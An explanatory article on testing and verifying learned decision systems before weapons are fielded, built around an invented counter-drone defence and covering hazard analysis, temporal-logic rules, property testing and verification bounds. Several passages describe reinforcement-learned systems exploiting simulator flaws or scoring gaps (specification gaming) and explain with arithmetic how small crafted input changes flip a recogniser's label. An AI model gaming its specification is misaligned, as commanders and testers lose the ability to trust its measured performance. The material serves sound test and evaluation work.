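# Testing and verifying learned decision systems before they are fielded in weapons

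## What is tested, and what testing before fielding has to show

A learned decision system is software that has been trained to choose actions or recommendations, whereas older weapon software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. In a weapon, a learned system may recognise targets in a camera image, steer a vehicle or missile, advise an operator whether to fire, or engage targets without human approval. Fielding a weapon means putting it into operational use, rather than using it in trials or exercises. Testing before fielding has to show that the system does what its commanders intend in the conditions it will meet, even though its designers often cannot explain why it gives a particular output.

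Armed forces already face this problem. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Armed forces are also under pressure to move faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued a memo in November 2026 to reform the historically lengthy approval of counter-drone weapons. Quicker approval probably leaves less time for tests, so the choice of tests matters more.

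### Written rules and learned functions

A hand-written rule might recommend engagement if an object is within 2 km, is closing faster than 30 metres per second and has no friendly aircraft near it. A reviewer can read the thresholds in that rule and place test cases on either side of each. Instead of writing thresholds, the designers of a learned component choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the formula scores well on some measure.

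In supervised learning, the measure is how well the function's answers match known ones. The designers collect examples, such as images that people have labelled "drone" or "bird", and the training procedure computes the function's average error over all of them. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The resulting function separates the training examples by whatever feature happens to distinguish them. If every drone in the collection flew against a clear sky and every bird against trees, the function may have learned to tell sky from trees. A related fault is overfitting, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines as matching the training data so closely that the model fails on new data.

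In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without labelled answers by acting in an environment, usually a simulator, and receiving a number called a reward after each step. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method can produce very capable agents. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight contest, one beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). But the designers specify only what earns reward, and training may find a way to earn it that depends on a flaw in the simulator or a gap in the scoring.

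Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends so that they field the same function they tested. Some systems keep learning in use, and the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that a test result describes such a system only as it was when tested. In the guidebook's example, a ground vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but it could impair the vehicle's performance on any other brown terrain.

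Anyone with access to a frozen network can read every weight, but the weights reveal little about its behaviour. A small network with 12 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 3 outputs has 5,187 adjustable numbers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any one pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula, but 128 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, about 3 × 10³⁸. Many of those patterns can never occur, and nobody can tell which by looking. The effect of a single weight depends on which other units are active, and therefore on all the other inputs, and no weight stands for a concept such as "friendly aircraft nearby". Researchers can sometimes work out what part of a network responds to, and can analyse small networks exactly by computer, but neither method gives a tester anything like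 a list of thresholds.

The National Academies committee draws the same contrast between two components that might be used in the same aircraft. A route-planning algorithm is "straightforward to prove" correct, while a neural network for target detection has a different structure and different vulnerabilities.

One of those vulnerabilities is sensitivity to small changes in the input, much of which can be explained with simple arithmetic. Suppose an image recogniser takes 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products. A total above zero means "drone" and a total below zero means "bird". Random noise of 0.01 on every pixel, too faint for a person to notice, mostly cancels out and moves the total by about 0.01. But if someone matches the direction of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, changes of the same size move the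 total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That is a hundred times as far, and enough to change the label of an image that scored −0.5 from "bird" to "drone". A real network is more complicated, but close to any given input it often behaves roughly like such a sum. So a tester who adds random noise and sees no change has learned little about what a deliberately chosen change would do.

### An invented counter-drone defence

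The following system and its numbers are invented. An airfield defends against small drones with radar, cameras and interceptors. A learned function receives the sensors' estimates for each approaching object and returns one of three recommendations: engage, hold fire, or refer to the operator, meaning that the operator should judge the case without advice. The operator decides whether to fire. The developers trained the function by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward for each hostile drone stopped, a large penalty for using force against anything else, and a small penalty for each referral, because the operator's attention is scarce. They froze the weights after training.

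The testers have picked out 12 factors that might affect the recommendation, and they have given each factor five levels.

| Test factor | Five levels |
|---|---|
| Range to the object | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 km |
| Speed | 5, 15, 30, 50, 80 m/s |
| Altitude | 20, 50, 100, 300, 1,000 m |
| Course, measured from a line to the airfield | 0, 45, 90, 135, 180 degrees |
| Apparent size on radar | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 m² |
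| Visibility | 0.2, 1, 3, 10, 20 km |
| Precipitation | none, light rain, steady rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Birds within 1 km of the object | 0, 5, 20, 50, 200 |
| Friendly aircraft within 5 km of the object | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Reply to an electronic identification query | valid, late, garbled, wrong, none |
| Objects approaching at once | 1, 2, 5, 10, 30 |
| Radar jamming | none, weak, moderate, strong, intermittent |

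The testers set these levels exactly, but the function receives only the sensors' estimates of them. In heavy rain, the sensors may report a drone at 2 km as an object at 2.3 km. The five levels are also only samples. Real speeds fall between the tested values of 30 and 50 metres per second, and a function that behaves well at both may still go wrong at 41.

### What failure means in each role

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on these weapons, defines failure broadly as a loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended, from causes that include human error, software faults, jamming and decoys. Its main aim is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Under the same definition, a counter-drone function that always holds fire also fails,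 because it does not perform as intended.

A target recognition system fails when it labels an object wrongly, and the consequences depend on the kind of error. A missed drone may hit an airfield, while a bird or an airliner labelled as a drone may draw fire. Accuracy figures can mislead when hostile objects are rare. Suppose a recogniser catches 99% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and one object in a hundred is a hostile drone. Out of 10,000 objects, it flags 99 hostile drones and 99 harmless objects, so half of its alarms are false. On a test set with equal numbers of each, only 1% of its alarms would be false.

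A learned component that steers can fail without misidentifying anything. It may hit an obstacle, lose its way, or carry an engagement outside the area or time the commander intended. Such failures often come from a change of setting. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for a low-intensity conflict, but is later needed in a war where the enemy blocks GPS. Errors also build up because each manoeuvre changes what the sensors pick up next, so a steering policy that is right at 999 moments out of 1,000 can still cause a crash.

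When the component only recommends, a wrong output does harm only if the operator acts on it. If the function wrongly recommends engagement in a fraction p of cases and the operator catches a fraction c of those errors, the rate of unintended engagements is p(1 − c). Tests of the software alone measure only p, while c depends on the display, the operator's training, how often the advice has been right before, and the time available. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting with AI may outrun people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the formula, that would mean c falls towards zero while an operator still nominally decides. The National Academies committee regards a human and a machine that share a task as the hardest thing to test, since mismatches between the two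 are difficult to anticipate or simulate.

Engagement without further operator input removes c, unless a supervisor can step in. The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a Pentagon push for AI in weapons while people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. For a tester, the label matters less than the mode the weapon is in. The invented defence could have a setting in which it fires automatically when thirty drones arrive together. Its testers would then have to examine the automatic mode, the change into it, and the case where the designers counted on a human to intervene and nobody did.

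### Verification, validation and the two kinds of testing

Verifying a system means checking it against its specification, the precise statement of what it must do or must never do. Validating it means checking, in the most realistic setting available, whether it meets the need behind the specification. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the specification for the counter-drone function might require it to refer an object to the operator whenever a friendly aircraft is within 5 km of that object. At a busy airfield, a friendly aircraft is nearly always that close. A function that always met this specification would refer nearly every object, and the operator could not answer the referrals in time, which would leave the airfield undefended.

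Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation data" are examples held back from training and used to tune the model, so a developer who reports good validation results may have shown nothing about military usefulness.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. It covers components and then the assembled whole, and checks technical performance against the specification and the contract. In operational testing, typical users try to accomplish a mission with the system under conditions as close as possible to combat. According to the National Academies committee, the United States Air Force has kept these phases separate for aircraft. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes into service. The committee concluded that this arrangement worked for some 70 years but fails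 for AI. It considers it certain that a deployed model will meet conditions absent from its training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Developers then retrain the model, and each retraining produces a different function, for which the old results are at best suggestive, so testing never ends for a system that needs constant retraining.

### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose the testers run the counter-drone function through 3,000 simulated engagements and every recommendation is right. What this shows depends on how they chose the engagements.

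If engineers picked the test cases by hand, passing them shows only that the function works on those inputs. Engineers can infer a good deal about how an artillery shell will perform between two tested ranges, because the same physics applies throughout. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that a learned component may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its outputs, so engineers need to justify separately any inference from tested cases to similar ones. Hand-picked cases are still valuable because a single failure disproves the claim that the function never fails and gives engineers something to repair.

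If the testers drew the cases at random from a stated mix of conditions, the same 3,000 passes show with 95% confidence that the function fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases from that mix. Unlike results from hand-picked cases, this limit also covers cases that nobody ran. But it limits only the average failure rate over the mix, so the function could still fail every time in some rare combination of conditions.

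A proof within bounds covers every input in a stated region. A verifier, a program that analyses the weights, might prove that the function never returns "engage" for any object with a valid identification reply, at any range from 0.5 to 8 km and any permitted value of the other inputs. That includes the speed of 41 metres per second that no tester tried. The proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, so it does not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also assumes that the sensors reported the reply correctly.

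### Opponents who adapt

Civilian engineers also have to test learned systems whose faults stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes them. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including these hidden faults and poor handling of uncertainty. Fog may defeat a car's pedestrian detector by chance, but an enemy will deliberately look for a weapon's weak point and exploit it again once that has worked.

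The US Department of Defense directive requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version also had the phrase about adaptive adversaries, but not the words on countermeasures, and it called for measures that would "ensure" this performance. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, regards the change to "sufficient confidence" as a softer requirement. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that a national security memorandum has ordered an update within 90 days, so the wording may change again.

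An opponent who adapts weakens the three kinds of evidence by different amounts. Suppose the counter-drone function fails to fire on hostile drones that fly slowly through a flock of birds, and this happens in 1 of 2,000 cases in the testers' mix. Their 3,000 random cases could easily contain no such event, and the statistical limit of 1 in 1,000 would still be correct. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can send every drone that way. The failure rate in that attack is then close to 100%, because the enemy has replaced the mix of conditions on which the limit was based. Hand-picked examples help only if someone on the test team thought of the trick first. A proof holds for every input inside the region it covers, including those the enemy chooses, so the enemy's best move is to go outside that region with a kind of drone or decoy that none of the 12 factors describes.

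The words "realistic and practicable" limit the countermeasures that testers must consider. Testers have to decide what an opponent could plausibly build, what he could learn by watching the system respond to repeated attacks, and how often he could try. If they underestimate any of these, the function may pass every test and still fail soon after it is fielded.

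## Writing requirements that a test can check

Testers can't count failures until someone has written down what a failure is. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes this as a particular problem for autonomous systems. Engineers can usually write workable requirements for hardware, power and communications, but often not for behaviour.

### From an aim to a specification

The commander of the invented airfield might start with the requirement "do not engage friendly aircraft". A tester can't check this as written, because "engage" could mean the function's recommendation or the operator's shot. The function also has no direct way to tell which aircraft are friendly, because it receives only the reply to an identification query and estimates of 11 other factors. A small friendly drone with a broken transponder may produce the same inputs as a hostile one.

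The engineers therefore have to split the aim into two requirements. The first is that the function must never return "engage" for an object with a valid identification reply. Testers can check every output against that requirement without knowing what the object was. The second covers friendly aircraft that send no valid reply, and could say, for example, that the function recommends engaging them in at most 1 of 1,000 cases drawn from a stated mix. Testers can check that only in a simulator or a trial, where they know which aircraft are friendly.

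A function that always holds fire would meet both requirements, so the engineers must also specify the duty to defend. When a hostile drone comes within 2 km, the function must return "engage" or "refer" within 5 seconds. A function that refers everything would still pass, so they add a limit of six referrals a minute. Turning the commander's five words into these four requirements meant that someone had to choose every number in them.

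All four apply within an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions, targets and enemy actions in which the designers intend the system to work. The airfield's testers can take the conditions from their 12 factors, which include ranges from 0.5 to 8 km and speeds from 5 to 80 metres per second. The targets are small drones, not cruise missiles. The enemy may send thirty drones at once, jam the radar and hide among birds, but the designers assume that he cannot forge a valid identification reply. If he learned to forge one, a function that met the requirement on valid replies would let his drones through.

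Narrowing the envelope makes requirements easier to write and to meet, but the guidebook warns that requirements simplified this way may be inadequate. The engineers also need a rule for what happens outside the envelope, because a network returns an output for any input, including an object moving at 120 metres per second that its designers never considered. The engineers could require the network to output "refer" for such an object, but this works only if the sensors measure the factor that puts it outside the envelope.

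Stating an envelope also limits what anyone may conclude from the tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing and evaluation practices to see whether their assumptions still hold for AI agents that plan over many steps and use software tools. It finds that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about how such agents behave, but that narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission envelope, may be possible if the methods mature. The counter-drone function has 12 fixed inputs and three outputs, so its envelope should be much easier to bound than an agent's.

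### Hazard analysis in four steps

The four requirements came from thinking hard about one sentence, an approach that can miss important ones. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is more systematic. It treats safety as a control problem, so it covers wrong commands and misunderstandings as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out its four steps.

The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the airfield. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst case. Leveson and Thomas advise against using words like "unsafe" or "unintended" in a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define them. This rules out "unintended engagement", the central term of the Pentagon's directive. The airfield's analysts would instead write something like "the defence launches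 an interceptor at an object that is not a hostile drone" (H1) and "a hostile drone comes within 500 metres of the runway and the defence has not engaged it" (H2). They then invert each hazard to get a constraint. H1, for example, becomes "the defence must launch interceptors only at hostile drones".

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The commander sets the rules, the function sends recommendations to the operator, and the operator launches interceptors. Radar and cameras send data to both the function and the operator. The analysts can treat a recommendation as a control action even though the operator may reject it, because a control action in STPA does not have to be obeyed.

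The third step takes each control action and looks for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the recommendation to engage, the analysts might find these:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The function does not recommend engaging a hostile drone that approaches through a flock of birds | H2 |
| Provided | The function recommends engaging a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed | H1 |
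| Too early, too late or out of order | The function recommends engaging an object beyond 3 km, before the cameras can identify it | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The function still recommends engaging more than 1 second after the object sends a valid reply | H1 |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. In the last row, the receiver may pass the reply on late, or the function may switch to "hold fire" at once while the operator's screen refreshes only every three seconds, so that he fires on old advice. Testing the function alone would never reveal the screen delay.

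Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, work through a similar chain, in which no part breaks, for an uncrewed aircraft that lands automatically. Its software has no measurement of the wind at the landing site. It infers a crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude and aborts the landing, although fuel is low. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, expects the aircraft to land, and does not order it to land in time.

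### STPA before the XQ-58A flew

Bowers, a flight test engineer, and Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also applied the method to a learned system that was about to fly. In July 2023 the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron first flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The team did STPA after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures.

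The analysts assumed that the network could do anything at any time, and examined whether the safeguards around it would be enough. One safeguard clipped each of the network's commands to a permitted range, but it did not stop dangerous combinations of permitted commands. It also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could have rocked the aircraft back and forth with growing force. Another safeguard switched the network off at set limits of speed and altitude. The testers could not easily change those limits, so they could test the switch only by flying to the real ones. The remote pilot had no direct sign of whether the network was in control, because the display could show "autonomy mode" when it was not.

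Official reviewers had already examined this aircraft, so the 50 issues are good evidence that ordinary reviews miss hazards of this sort. They are weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the work took up to 11 days, including training, and no second team spent the same time on a different analysis. The count also does not show how likely any issue was to cause an accident. According to the guidebook, STPA does not directly produce probabilities, and its quality varies with the analysts' expertise. The team could offer only makeshift remedies for some issues because the design was already fixed, so Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

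### Rules about time, and a score for each run

Under the hold-fire rule in the third row of the table, the function must not recommend engaging an object more than 3 km away. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules like this one, which concern quantities that change over time. A computer can check rules written in it against the log of a run. The symbol □[a,b] means "at every moment from a to b seconds", and ◇[a,b] means "at some moment from a to b seconds".

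Let r be the range in kilometres. The function computes a score for each of its three recommendations and returns the one with the highest score. Let m be the higher of the scores for "hold fire" and "refer", minus the score for "engage", so that the function recommends engaging when m is below zero. For a run of 40 seconds, the rule is

□[0,40] (r > 3 → m > 0)

where the arrow means "if … then". The duty to defend fits a pattern that Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, describe as common: whenever one thing happens, another must follow within a set time. With h for a hostile drone's range and a for a number that is positive when the function returns "engage" or "refer", it reads □[0,40] (h < 2 → ◇[0,5] a > 0).

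Deshmukh and colleagues also define a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule. A comparison such as m > 0 scores m itself. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. □ takes the lowest score in its time window and ◇ takes the highest. "If r > 3 then m > 0" is the same as "r is not above 3, or m > 0", so the hold-fire rule scores

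ρ = min over t of max(3 − r(t), m(t))

A positive score means the run kept the rule, a negative score means it broke the rule, and the size of the score shows by how much. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) treat a score of exactly zero as inconclusive.

Suppose a drone flies straight at the airfield at 50 metres per second and the testers log the run every ten seconds.

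| Time (s) | r (km) | 3 − r | m | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** |
| 30 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.9 |

The lowest value in the last column is 0.1, so the logged run narrowly satisfies the rule. At 20 seconds the drone was still 100 metres outside the limit, and the function was close to recommending engagement. A pass/fail result would not have shown how narrow the margin was. Search programs can also use the score to look for worse scenarios.

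The real run may still have broken the rule. If m fell steadily between 20 and 30 seconds, it reached zero at 21 seconds, but the drone didn't cross the 3 km line until 22. The function would then have recommended engaging an object that was too far away for one second, without this appearing in the log. The testers also have to decide whether r is the true range or the sensors' estimate. If it is the estimate, they can check the function by itself, but recommending engagement of a drone at 3.1 km then breaks no rule if the radar places it at 2.9 km. The choice of units also affects the score, which compares distances with points on the function's internal scale. A margin of 50 metres counts as 0.05 if distances are in kilometres and 50 if they are in metres.

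Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, applied such a rule to a learned throttle controller in an F-16 simulator. The aircraft had to stay within 5% of its commanded speed for the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run, and it did so in all 20 runs. In the hardest setting, they added noise, delay, a throttle limit, a different aerodynamic model and a sudden change of commanded speed, and tightened the rule to 2% over the last 5 seconds. The controller then met the rule in 12 of 20 runs. Because the rule was also stricter, the drop does not measure the effect of the disturbances alone. The average robustness score was still positive, at 0.006, despite the eight failed runs, so reporting only the average can hide failures.

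### Tests without a known right answer

In software testing, an oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. Many of the counter-drone function's inputs have no oracle, because experts would disagree about whether to hold fire or refer. Testers can still check statements that must be true whatever the right answer is.

Property-based testing starts from a statement that must hold for every input in some class. A program generates thousands of random inputs, runs the function on each and checks whether the statement holds. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists direct translations of safety properties among the possible oracles for learned policies. At the airfield, the program could give every generated object a valid identification reply and vary the other 11 factors. Any "engage" would then be a failure, and testers wouldn't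 have to decide whether "hold fire" or "refer" would have been better. Many such programs also simplify the failing input. If the failure remains after the program removes the snow, the birds and the jamming, the engineers know that those conditions did not cause it.

Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for two or more related inputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses factorials as an example. A tester who does not know the factorial of 12 still knows that the factorial of 13 must be 13 times as large. For the counter-drone function, testers could take a case in which it returns "hold fire" and change only the number of friendly aircraft nearby from 0 to 1. Adding a friendly aircraft is no reason to fire, so the second output must not be "engage".

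It is hard to choose relations that are actually true. *DeepTest* (2017) tested self-driving software on the relation that a car's steering angle should hardly change when the same scene has different weather or lighting. If the permitted change is very small, harmless differences raise false alarms, and if it is large, the test misses real faults. Weapons testers need to be even more careful, because fog may be a good reason to change from "engage" to "refer". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a broken relation may need further analysis before anyone calls it a fault. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, states that these relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a function that always holds fire would pass the test with the extra friendly aircraft.

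### How requirements go wrong

No test can settle whether a system meets a requirement such as "respond promptly to threats", because the developer and the tester can each decide afterwards what "promptly" meant. Adding detail does not always help. In the guidebook's example, engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but the tool is itself an object, so the requirements conflict. If they then forbid contact only with listed objects, the arm may hit anything the list omits. Or they may delete every detailed requirement as untestable, which leaves the designer without enough information to build the behaviour.

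Some cases are also missing because plans written for people leave out what people would infer. A human gunner probably needs no written rule against shooting down a drone directly above the airfield's fuel store. The learned function needs that rule, but it would also need another input to follow it, because none of its 12 inputs describes what lies beneath the object.

Testers can miss a case even after someone has described it if they group it with others that look similar. Richard and colleagues imagine an AI agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignment", test one, and perhaps never see the dangerous one.

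A measurable requirement may also be a poor substitute for what the commander wants. The speed rule in Beirami and Islam's F-16 experiment covers only the end of each run, so an aircraft could fly at any speed for the first 50 seconds and still satisfy it. Similarly, if twenty doubtful objects arrive in one minute, a function can stay under the airfield's cap on referrals by guessing what fourteen of them are. When training produces a function that scores well by exploiting such a gap, engineers call the result specification gaming.

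### Law and the commander's intent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises international humanitarian law as requiring attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, follow the rule of proportionality and take all feasible precautions beforehand. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the commander's plan.

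Some researchers think that engineers can encode at least part of the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) turns targeting law into measures for judging the decisions of language models, and takes thresholds for civilian harm from the Non-combatant Casualty Value, an American military concept. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014) goes much further and proposes a weapon that stays locked until software has verified that an attack complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. But this assumes that software can verify compliance, which is the point in dispute.

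*Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) reports the opposing view that these rules call for qualitative judgments that machines could not make and were unlikely to make soon. Much of that view was a forecast about technology, and AI has improved enormously since 2019. But however capable a system is, even if it judges proportionality as well as an experienced commander, testers will often have no agreed answer to mark it against.

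Testers can check whether the function keeps expected civilian casualties under a numerical ceiling. Such a ceiling is worth having, but an attack that stays under it may still be unlawful. Suppose that debris from intercepting a drone would cause an expected 0.2 civilian casualties in a nearby village. That might be acceptable if the drone is about to hit a barracks with a hundred people inside, and excessive if it is heading for an empty taxiway.

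Engineers do better to encode the prohibitions and require the output "refer" wherever a case needs weighing. At the airfield, they could add a map of inhabited areas to the function's inputs and require it to refer the case to the operator for judgment whenever debris might land in one. Testers can check whether the function makes those referrals.

The same approach works for some of the commander's intent. If he wants to keep ten interceptors for an attack he expects at dusk, the engineers can give the function the number remaining and a minimum to keep, but they cannot write down every reason he might change his mind.

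In automatic mode, the defence fires without an operator when thirty drones arrive together, so it cannot refer the decision to a person. The commander therefore has to make the judgment beforehand, for a particular place and period. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" as a way for people to take moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. Testers could check whether the defence stays within such a directive, but not whether the commander's estimate of civilian harm still holds when the drones arrive.

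## Counting the cases and testing all of them where possible

Once the airfield's testers have checkable requirements, they could try to run every case. Their 12 factors have five levels each, which gives 5¹² = 244,140,625 combinations. A simulator that completes 1,000 engagements a second would run them all in under three days, so the testers would not have to decide which cases to leave out.

But the 12 factors omit wind, the position of the sun, the terrain behind the object and much else. If the testers add eight more factors with five levels each, there are 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, and the same simulator would need about 3,000 years to run them. A thousand simulators in parallel would cut that to three years, but five more factors of the same kind would multiply the time by 3,125. Live testing of even the original table would take about 28,000 years at an hour of flying per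 case.

Researchers at IDA, an institute that does studies for the Pentagon, make the same point about cars. Ordinary testing works for anti-lock brakes and hands-free parking because only a few quantities matter. They expect that to change as cars gain sensors and software controls more of the driving.

These counts also assume the enemy does nothing new once an engagement has started. Suppose a hostile drone can climb, dive, turn left, turn right or hold its course at each of 10 steps. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences for every combination of conditions. The total rises to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ runs, which would take about 75,000 years, and each further step multiplies that total by five.

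### The Pentagon's position

The Department of Defense guidebook lists weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces, and puts the possible conditions and scenarios "in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". It says that complex uses often make complete testing impossible before deployment. Its advice on AI models refers without qualification to "the impossibility of exhaustive pre-deployment testing" and gives this as the reason for monitoring a model after fielding. The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of its test office, calls comprehensive testing only "challenging" for many AI components.

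A thousand simulators, each running 1,000 cases a second, would get through a trillion cases in under 12 days. The guidebook recommends fast simulation over trillions of scenarios, but it warns that methods covering so many circumstances do so by simplifying them, while the most accurate tests are slow and expensive and cover few. Most real conditions also vary continuously, so any finite list of cases has gaps.

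### Between the tested points

Suppose an object sends a valid identification reply, so "engage" would be a failure, and testers run the function with the object moving at 30 and 50 metres per second. Suppose also that the function's three scores change linearly between those speeds.

| Speed (m/s) | Hold fire | Refer | Engage | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (tested) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | hold fire |
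| 36 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | hold fire |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **engage** |
| 44 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | refer |
| 50 (tested) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | refer |

The function passes both tests but still recommends firing on a friendly aircraft travelling at 41 metres per second. ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of collisions, can behave the same way because it blends the scores stored at neighbouring points of a table. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) shows how an instruction can have the best score in the middle of a cell of that table without having the best score at any corner.

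Testers can close such gaps if they know how much the scores can change as the input changes. At 30 metres per second, the best other score beats "engage" by 0.4, which is the margin m from the hold-fire rule. If m can change by at most 0.05 for each metre per second, it cannot reach zero until the speed has changed by 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 metres per second. The test at 30 therefore covers every speed up to 38, and the test at 50 covers every speed down to 42. The failure lies between 38 and 42, and a third test at 40 would have found it.

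The general argument needs a number L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

m(y) is therefore at least m(x) − L × distance(x, y). This bound is zero or more whenever y is within m(x)/L of x, so one passing test covers all the inputs within that distance.

To count the tests, we rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 and define the distance between two inputs as the largest change in any single factor. If every tested point passes with a margin of at least 0.1 and L is 5, each test covers 0.02 on either side. Points 0.04 apart then leave no gaps, so 25 points are enough for each factor. Five factors need 25⁵ tests, about 9.8 million, which the simulator could run in under three hours. Twelve factors need 25¹² tests, about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take nearly two million years.

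The number of points to test depends on how distance is measured. If the engineers know L only for straight-line distance, the corners of each cell are further from the tested point, so the engineers need 56 points per factor in five dimensions and 87 in twelve. The totals rise to 551 million and about 2 × 10²³.

L is also hard to find. Engineers can calculate a safe upper limit for it by multiplying together the most that each layer of the network can amplify a change. But this limit is usually far too high, and in 12 dimensions doubling L multiplies the number of tests by 4,096. Engineers could instead use the steepest slope seen in tests, but they would lose the guarantee, because the slope may be steeper between the tested points.

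The margin can't stay at 0.1 everywhere either. If a function sometimes recommends engaging, m must pass through zero at some inputs, and no grid is fine enough close to those inputs. The argument therefore suits rules that forbid "engage" throughout a region, such as the rule on valid replies.

### Removing the points between

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid the problem by rounding each input to the nearest grid point before the network receives it, both in testing and in use. The network can then receive only grid points, so running it on every one of them is a complete check.

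Jia and Rinard rounded the inputs to a grid and ran every grid point through networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. The networks had five inputs, and the grid had 860,672 points. One processor core ran the smaller network on all of them in 0.38 seconds and the larger in 0.87 seconds. Because the check can run the same program that will be fielded, it avoids the small arithmetic errors that can mislead other verifiers. Jia and Rinard recommend the method when the grid is small enough to run in full and rounding leaves the answers accurate enough.

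If the airfield's engineers rounded every input to the five levels in the test table, they could check all 244 million combinations in under two minutes at the smaller network's speed. But a drone at 1.4 km would get the recommendation for 1 km, and one at 1.6 km would get the recommendation for 2 km. Rounding to 25 levels would be finer, but the engineers would again have 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations to check.

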